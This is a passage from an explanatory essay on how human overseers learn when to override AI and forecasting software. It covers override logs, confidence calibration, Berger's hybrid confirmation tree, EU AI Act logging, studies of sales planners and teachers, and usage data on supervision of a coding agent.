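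The size of the difference is also uncertain. Everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, so the seven with miscalibrated advice may have been harder to correct. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that question difficulty and learning could have affected the results.

A log of outcomes could have shown participants in Fregosi's study that the AI's confidence labels were almost useless as a guide. Of the 15 puzzles labeled high or low confidence, only eight had a label that matched whether the AI was right. Participants had no way to discover this because the procedure did not include telling them the right answers. Li and Steyvers found that people who received immediate feedback could learn to reinterpret distorted confidence scores, but the distortion was consistent in most of their groups. Fregosi's study mixed accurate and misleading labels, so the best response would have been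 to ignore the labels altogether.

Organisations can combine an AI's track record with its reported confidence by counting how often it was right at each confidence level. If it was right in only 70 of the last 100 cases where it reported 95% confidence, an overseer should read "95%" as 70%.

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can mislead an overseer when she disagrees with the AI's recommendation. Suppose the AI reports 95% confidence in 100 cases and is right in 95 of them. The overseer disputes ten of the 100, and those ten include all five of the AI's mistakes. The AI is then right in only half of the disputes, even though its score is accurate across all 100 cases. She would need a separate count of the high-confidence recommendations she disputed, and for a good AI there may be very few.

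### How an accurate log can mislead

Putting the invented example's headline figure of 80% at the top of a dashboard would make it look as though 80% of overrides were mistakes, when the true figure is 60%. The dashboard should therefore show accepted and overridden cases separately.

The figure for overrides is less certain because it comes from only 20 cases. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from 39% to 78%, compared with 71% to 87% for the overall figure. The log therefore measures the AI's overall accuracy much more precisely than its accuracy in the cases she overrode, although she needs the second figure more.

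A rough calculation shows how long she would have to wait to find out who is usually right in their disputes. To rule out an even split between herself and the AI, the observed share must differ from 50% by more than 1.96 standard errors. With *n* disputes and an observed share of 60%, this requires

0.6 − 0.5 > 1.96 × 0.5/√*n*

which means that *n* must be at least 97. At 20 overrides per 100 cases, she needs nearly 500 cases. Even then she has only about an even chance of a clear answer, because if the true share is 60%, the observed share will fall below 60% about half the time. For an 80% chance she needs almost 200 disputes, or nearly 1,000 cases.

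Her department could get there sooner by pooling everyone's logs, but how often the AI is right in a disagreement depends on who is disagreeing with it. In a hospital like the ones in the Singapore mammography study, a pooled figure would lead consultants to defer to the AI a little too often and junior residents to defer too rarely.

Missing outcomes can distort the log further if bad results are easier to discover than good ones. Suppose a hospital learns about an override mainly when a patient complains. It discovers nine of the overseer's 12 wrong overrides but only two of her eight right ones. In her log, the AI was right in 9 of 11 disputes, or 82%, when the true figure is 60%. The hospital would do better to choose some disputed cases at random and establish the right answer in each, even if this gave it fewer results. It should also leave the other outcomes blank and show how many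 there are, so that nobody counts an override as right merely because no one complained.

Software updates create another difficulty. Suppose the AI was right in 10 of the first 14 disputes, its developer then released a new version, and the AI was right in 2 of the next 6. The update may have made the AI much worse in the cases that matter, but a difference this large between such small groups could also arise by chance. The overseer could combine the versions and get 12 out of 20, but she may then be relying on the record of software she no longer uses, and counting only the new version leaves her with six cases. The log should at least show which version made each recommendation, so that she can compare them. She could also run the new version on the old disputes, provided the developer hadn't used them to improve it.

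Having an AI summarise a long log is risky because people can adopt a summary's mistakes as their own memories, as the road-sign experiment showed. If a summary misstated why a doctor overrode a recommendation, a good decision could look careless, even to her. The same could happen if the software drafted the reason and she merely approved it. Ordinary software can count results without rewriting anything, and reviewers can read the doctor's original words to learn her reasons.

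Overseers may also write differently if they expect a manager or a court to read the log. A radiologist who is 95% sure might write "70%" so that she looks cautious if she is wrong. Her entries would then make her look underconfident, and she would lose the accurate record of her own judgment that the log was mainly meant to provide. No study cited here measures this effect, but it follows from the same fear of blame that could make people accept advice they doubt.

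If the log changes the overseer's behaviour, its figures may stop applying. Suppose she reads that her unsure overrides are usually wrong and stops making them. The old 60% figure will no longer describe her overrides, because the remaining ones will be a different set of cases. With no new unsure overrides in the log, she may also not notice if a later version of the AI starts getting those cases wrong. She could still track those cases by recording her own answer before seeing the AI's, because the log would then include the disagreements in which she accepted the AI's answer.

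### Judging first and comparing afterwards

If the overseer writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's, the organisation can calculate her accuracy alone, the AI's accuracy, and the accuracy of each when they disagree. This takes time, and she may wrongly override the AI more often because she is attached to her first answer.

Berger and colleagues avoided that attachment by having a second person, who had seen neither answer, settle any disagreement between the first person and the AI. They call this a hybrid confirmation tree. On a yes-or-no question, two people must independently disagree with the AI to override it.

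Suppose each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all their errors are independent. The procedure's accuracy is then

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

The first term covers cases that the first person and the AI both get right. In the second, the AI is wrong but both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. If the AI is right 80% of the time and each person 70%, the procedure is right in 82.6% of cases. About 38 cases in 100 go to the second person, and 17 of those end in overrides, roughly ten of them right. With the same AI, each person must be right more than two-thirds of the time for the procedure to be right more often than the AI alone.

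Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so real errors are not independent. In Berger's data, the second person often sided with the AI when it was wrong, and in those cases the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice-taking. An organisation that adopted the procedure would be more vulnerable if an update made the AI worse.

The benefits also depended on the participants' skill. In the five datasets that allowed this comparison, the weakest third of decision-makers gained 8 points over ordinary advice-taking, while the strongest third gained only 1.9. When the second person was a weak performer, people did slightly worse than with ordinary advice. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the most skilled people for settling disagreements, which arose in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

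Berger and colleagues made their comparison by pairing people who had already judged the same cases alone, so the "second person" never knew that anyone disagreed. In a hospital, a senior radiologist who received only disputed scans would know that each was difficult, and might examine it more closely or try to guess which answer came from the AI.

The procedure does not require anyone to decide how much to trust the AI. A radiologist would judge each scan before knowing what the AI found, so even badly misremembering her past overrides would not affect the result. Managers would still need a log to decide whether the AI was worth using.

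### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some logging for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. According to the fuller text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications of the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and monitor its operation under Article 26. Article 14 covers human oversight, including the overseer's ability to disregard or reverse an output.

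The duty to identify substantial modifications could help an overseer tell whether an old track record still applies. But the general logging requirement does not specifically mention the overseer's decision, the reason for it or the eventual outcome. A lender might meet the requirement with detailed records of what the software did and still be unable to count its staff's wrong overrides. To count them, it would have to record what its staff decided and find out what happened afterwards.

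The requirements for many high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. Stand-alone systems for purposes such as credit assessment, employment and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

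## Do people in real jobs learn when to override?

Companies that forecast sales have kept something close to an override log for decades. Software predicts how much of each product will sell next month, a planner keeps or changes the figure, and the company later records what it sold. Most of this software is not AI in the current sense, since it extrapolates from past sales with statistical formulas, but the planner works like an overseer in an AI-first workflow. Unlike a lender, who never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, the planner can check both forecasts against actual sales, whichever one the company used. The exception is a product that runs out, because its sales don't show how much more people would have bought. If repetition and clear outcomes were enough to teach people when to override, these planners should have learned it.

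### Which changes to a sales forecast help

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food manufacturer, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. On average, planners changed 75% of the software's forecasts, and at the food manufacturer they changed 91%. Many of the changes were tiny. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that planners made some of them mainly to show they were still doing their jobs. A consultant also told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, before they get tired.

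Excluding the retailer, planners' changes to the software's forecasts cut the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Large changes usually helped, while small ones made little difference or did harm. This is probably because planners need confidence to make a large change, so they make one only when they have reliable information about something the software can't anticipate. The result doesn't imply that a planner with a vague feeling about a product should make a bigger change.

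Downward changes helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward changes moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism, often picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing. If the planners had made only their downward changes, they would have cut the average error by more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

A planner could find this pattern by counting her upward and downward changes separately. She would also need a record of her reasons to find out which upward changes were worth keeping. In a survey of forecasters, 69% said their companies kept such a record, but none of the four companies Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

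The retailer's planners looked much worse. Their upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But they were often estimating how much stock the shops needed so that a product would rarely run out, and calling that a forecast of sales. Some of those overrides may have been sensible decisions about stock, although the retailer had never checked. Anyone who scores an override log could also mistake a decision for a prediction. A radiologist might recall a woman who has a 10% chance of cancer without predicting that she has it. If the log counts the recall as a wrong override whenever the woman turns out to be healthy, a cautious radiologist will look incompetent.

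Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in *Forecast value added in demand planning*. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while large downward changes were more likely to improve it. There was little evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to cues that were of little or no use for predicting sales.

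### The month after a costly override

Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, tested whether planners at a multinational drug company were more careful with a product the month after they had made its forecast much worse. They analysed 18,192 changes to statistical forecasts over two years. According to the published breakdown, planners moved the forecast in the right direction about 63% of the time, but in 14% of all cases they moved it so far that it became less accurate, so only 49% of the changes improved the forecast.

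The researchers measured each change with a ratio:

β = (planner's forecast − software's forecast) ÷ (actual sales − software's forecast)

A β of 1 is a perfect correction, and a negative β means the planner moved the forecast the wrong way. The planner's error is |1 − β| times the software's, so a change helps only if β is between 0 and 2. Petropoulos and colleagues called a change a "big loss" if the planner's error was more than twice the software's (β below −1 or above 3). About a quarter of the changes were big losses.

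The table compares what planners did next with the same product. The first two rows come from the published counts. A "very large" change is one in the top quarter after adjusting for how much the product's forecasts usually vary.

| | After a big loss | After any other result |
|---|---|---|
| Next change was very large | 30% | 23% |
| Next change was another big loss | 33% | 23% |
| Planners' average error, compared with the software's | 14% higher | 2% lower |

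After a big loss, planners also tended to repeat the direction of their mistake. A planner who raises a forecast and then sells less than she predicted has reason to aim lower next time. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance that a small change went in the direction that would correct the last error was about 50% after an ordinary result and 30% after a big loss.

Petropoulos and colleagues considered several innocent explanations. Planners might deliberately aim high because running out of a drug is worse than having too much of it, but they lowered forecasts too often for that to explain the pattern. The data also did not suggest that planners had foreseen a real event and misjudged its timing. The researchers conclude that planners persisted in a mistaken belief and ignored the sales figures, although planners at this company had said in an earlier survey that they reviewed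 their past performance when making new forecasts.

Some of these planners may not have noticed their losses. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 1,000 packs, the planner raises this to 1,100 and the company sells 1,020. Her error is four times the software's, which counts as a big loss, but the company has only 80 packs left over. The software is also likely to be more accurate for some products than for others. Where it is usually almost right, even a modest change will be a big loss month after month. This could explain part of the gap between 33% and 23% without any reaction to the previous month. Habit could explain the direction of the changes, since a planner who always raises the forecast for a certain product will also raise it after a big loss.

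These objections weaken the claim that a big loss makes planners bolder. But the planners still failed to learn, since they kept the same habit through two years of monthly sales figures. In the updating formula, their belief in their own changes seems to have had a learning rate close to zero.

The planners' changes still contained useful information. Petropoulos and colleagues recalculated the forecasts that followed big losses, using the midpoint between the planner's figure and the software's. The planners' own forecasts had been 14% worse than the software's, but the midpoints were 3.5% better. The planners often moved the forecast in the right direction but too far. A change does harm once it is more than twice the ideal size, but if it is halved, the original can be up to four times the ideal size before it does harm. A company that halved its planners' changes might not get the full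 benefit, because planners who knew about the rule could double their changes.

### Showing planners their own record

In August and September 2007, the same drug company brought planners from 21 countries to its headquarters and showed them statistics on how they changed forecasts and how accurate the results were. It also explained how the software worked. This is the nearest thing to a test of an override log in a real job. Legerstee and Franses (2011), in *Do experts’ SKU forecasts improve after feedback?*, compared 8,411 forecasts from the 13 months up to the session with 1,941 from the three months after it. (An SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is a single product line.)

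The planners already saw the sales figures every month, and part of their bonus depended on accuracy, yet before the session they changed 99.7% of the software's forecasts. Afterwards, although they had just learned that they interfered too much, they still changed 98.4%. Their changes did get smaller, from an average of 27.5% of the software's forecast to 20.2%, and the share of upward changes fell from 57% to 54%.

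The evidence on accuracy is less clear. Before the session, the planners' forecasts were on average about 10 units further from actual sales than the software's, and afterwards they were about 70 units closer. That improvement falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066, in a test for improvement only). An average in units also depends heavily on the best-selling products. Measured relative to each product's sales, the planners went from 1.8% worse than the software to 0.2% worse, a change that could easily be due to chance.

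The planners who reduced the size of their changes the most tended to gain the most accuracy. But there were only 21 planners, so a few extreme cases could produce much of that link, and one planner had been changing forecasts by an average of 106%. Legerstee and Franses had no comparison group that missed the session, and they compared October to December with a period that covered the whole year, so the season may also have affected the results. They also could not separate the effect of the planners' own records from that of the lesson about the software. Another firm bought the company in 2008 and many of the planners left, so nobody knows whether the new habits lasted.

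### Knowing something the software does not

The best reason to override a forecast is information that the software lacks, such as a promotion planned for next month. A planner who has such information should rely heavily on her own judgment for that product and very little on it for the others. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to do something simpler, which is to average their own prediction with the algorithm's and use the same weight every time:

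final forecast = *w* × own forecast + (1 − *w*) × algorithm's forecast

Suppose the software predicts sales of 1,000 packs every month. In an ordinary month, the planner guesses 1,200 and the company sells 1,000. In a month with a promotion, she guesses 1,600 and is right. If *w*, the weight on her own guess, is 0.5, her final forecasts are 1,100 and 1,300, which miss by 100 and 300 packs. Raising *w* to 0.8 cuts the promotion month's error to 120 but increases the ordinary month's to 160. No fixed weight suits both months, because she should rely more on her own guess when she knows something important.

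In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to give its predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. The participants were not working planners, but if planners do the same, it would help explain why those in the pooled data made so little use of what they knew.

Two remedies reduced people's error in further experiments. Telling people which information the algorithm used, but not how it used it, cut their error by 25%, presumably because they could then tell what it had left out. The error fell by 34% when people were steered away from averaging and departed from the algorithm's prediction only on the basis of their private information. Under this second remedy, the planner in the example would start from the forecast of 1,000 packs and add only what she expected the promotion to contribute.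 If she expected 550, she would be off by 50. In ordinary months she would leave the forecast alone.

This is compatible with the drug company's results, where taking the midpoint between the two forecasts helped because the planners' changes were usually too large. A planner who knew when to change the forecast and when to leave it alone would do better than either the midpoint or the full changes.

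*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) suggests that experienced child-welfare staff can tell when to override a tool. It examines hotline workers who decide whether reports of possible child abuse need investigation. A tool showed them a risk score for each report, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

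Nobody had told the workers which scores were wrong, but they did have the caller's account, which is the kind of private information that makes an override worthwhile. The researchers identified errors by working out what the tool should have shown, without using outcomes. That is a strength, because the true level of risk to a child often never becomes clear. But a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about the child, and the study provides less evidence about whether workers would catch that kind of mistake. It also doesn't show that workers learned when to override by practicing it, since they may have been using the judgment they had before the tool arrived.

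### Years of experience

Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, argue that experience has two opposing effects on how much people benefit from an algorithm's advice. As people gain experience, they get better at judging the advice, though they improve less with each additional year. They also become more reluctant to accept it. The benefit should therefore rise with experience at first and later fall.

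An experiment tested this at a large Indian technology company, where IT support staff solve problems such as failed logins by finding the right set of instructions among more than 7,000. A new tool used the description of a problem to list the most likely instructions, then carried out the set the worker chose. The 154 volunteers, who had up to 15 years' experience, were given four hours to work through eight problems. Each was meant to solve four by hand and almost identical versions of those four with the tool. The tool's first suggestion was right about 90% of the time, and the right instructions were always somewhere on its list, although the volunteers did not know this.

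On average, the tool made no significant difference to the number of problems people solved, but its effect varied with experience, as predicted. Workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool than by hand, the most experienced did about equally well either way, and the least experienced did worse with it. The tool's records showed that both the least and the most experienced workers had ignored correct advice. In interviews, the least experienced seemed unable to judge the suggestions. The most experienced were best equipped to use the tool, but they trusted their own understanding of the company's systems and felt more accountable for anything that went wrong if they accepted its advice. Fear of blame therefore pushed them towards overriding, the opposite of defensive acceptance.

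The study compares different people rather than following the same people over time. Senior staff got different problems from junior staff, although Allen and Choudhury found the same pattern within the middle grade alone. More importantly, "experience" here means years in IT. A worker with 12 years in IT had never used this tool before spending an hour learning it. Her reluctance might have disappeared after a month of correct recommendations, or grown after one bad mistake by the tool.

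Teachers in another recent experiment made the opposite error. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a June 2026 study by Rigissa Megalokonomou, Sofoklis Goulas and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos. More than 1,300 Greek teachers saw a student's work with a grade that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. The researchers randomly told some teachers that another teacher had given the grade and the rest that an AI had. Teachers corrected lenient grades about equally often in both groups, but were significantly less likely to correct a harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI.

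Monash Business School reports that the AI label widened the "grading fairness gap" by 22%. It does not give the correction rates, so it is hard to say how many students the effect would harm. But because the researchers assigned the labels at random and everyone saw the same work, a lack of grading skill can't explain the difference. Megalokonomou suggests that people interpret strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. Teachers may also have assumed that the AI was applying a marking scheme strictly, in which case a harsh grade would have looked like a difference in policy.

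Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge the AI's harsh grades. The AI's grades were always wrong, whereas the list from the tool in the IT experiment always included the right instructions. Rejecting everything the AI suggested would therefore have been correct in the grading experiment and a mistake in the IT one. Because of this, the two experiments don't show that novices defer too much and veterans too little, or whether experience makes people more selective.

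### Practice with the same systems

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes quiz tournaments in which 23 expert players received a mixture of right and wrong advice from AI systems. The players were not at work, but they had years of competitive experience, wanted to win and met the same systems repeatedly. Before each game, a team chose two of 16 systems as partners. In the part of the game most relevant here, the players agreed on an answer, saw each partner system's suggestion, confidence and explanation, and then gave a final answer. This human-first workflow produced 1,440 decisions over 24 matches.

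The combined teams did better than either the people or the AI systems alone. Players more often failed to adopt a correct answer from an AI (3.7%) than gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one (1.5%). Wrong overrides were far more common when one of the two systems supported the players' wrong answer. Players then failed to adopt a correct suggestion about 60% of the time (60.7% in the paper's abstract and 57.6% in its introduction). Gor and colleagues describe the 3.7% as a share of the opportunities for the AI to help, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the 60% unless it also counts decisions in which the players needed no help.

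Gor and colleagues attribute the 60% to confirmation bias, and find that the strongest teams were particularly prone to it. But sticking with an answer can be sensible when one of two advisers independently agrees with it. The figure covers only cases in which the players were wrong, so it leaves out the times when they stuck with a right answer for the same reason. Players also could not have relied on the systems' stated confidence to decide whether to switch, because it was little better than chance at indicating who was right when players and AI disagreed.

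The players had many chances to learn about their AI partners. In another part of the game, the systems could answer questions by themselves, and the players could see whether they were right. A team could also "mute" a system, which stopped it from answering alone for the rest of the game. A system's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. After the opening words of a question, about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the system. Muted systems still made suggestions in the other part of the game, so a team that no longer trusted a system to answer at the right time could still use its knowledge.

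Over successive rounds, the teams' error rate in the collaborative questions fell from 28% to 18%. This is the most direct sign in these studies that people improve with practice, but the tournament's format could also explain the lower error rate. Losing teams dropped out after the first phase, so stronger teams played more of the later games. Each game also had its own theme, and some themes may have been easier than others. Finally, teams chose their AI partners again before every round, so a team that learned to pick better systems would make fewer mistakes even if it never got better at recognising a wrong suggestion. That skill is still useful, but few radiologists can choose which AI they use from day to day.

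Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, now provide a much larger record of people supervising the same system over months. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported how people used its agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks permission before taking certain actions, but users can approve everything automatically. New users did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who had used the agent for about 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

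The two trends are compatible. Users who approve each step can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, but users who approve everything in advance have to interrupt. More interruptions may therefore mean that experienced users supervise differently, not that their trust in the agent has changed. The figures may also partly reflect who keeps using the agent, since people who never came to trust it are less likely to reach their 750th session.

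These data record what users did, but not whether they were right to do it. An interruption might prevent a serious mistake, stop the agent just before it solved the problem, or add a detail the user forgot to mention. A user who approves everything may have learned that the agent is reliable on her kind of project, or she may just be tired of clicking. To tell these apart, researchers would need to check a random sample of actions, including ones nobody interrupted, just as they would with an override log.
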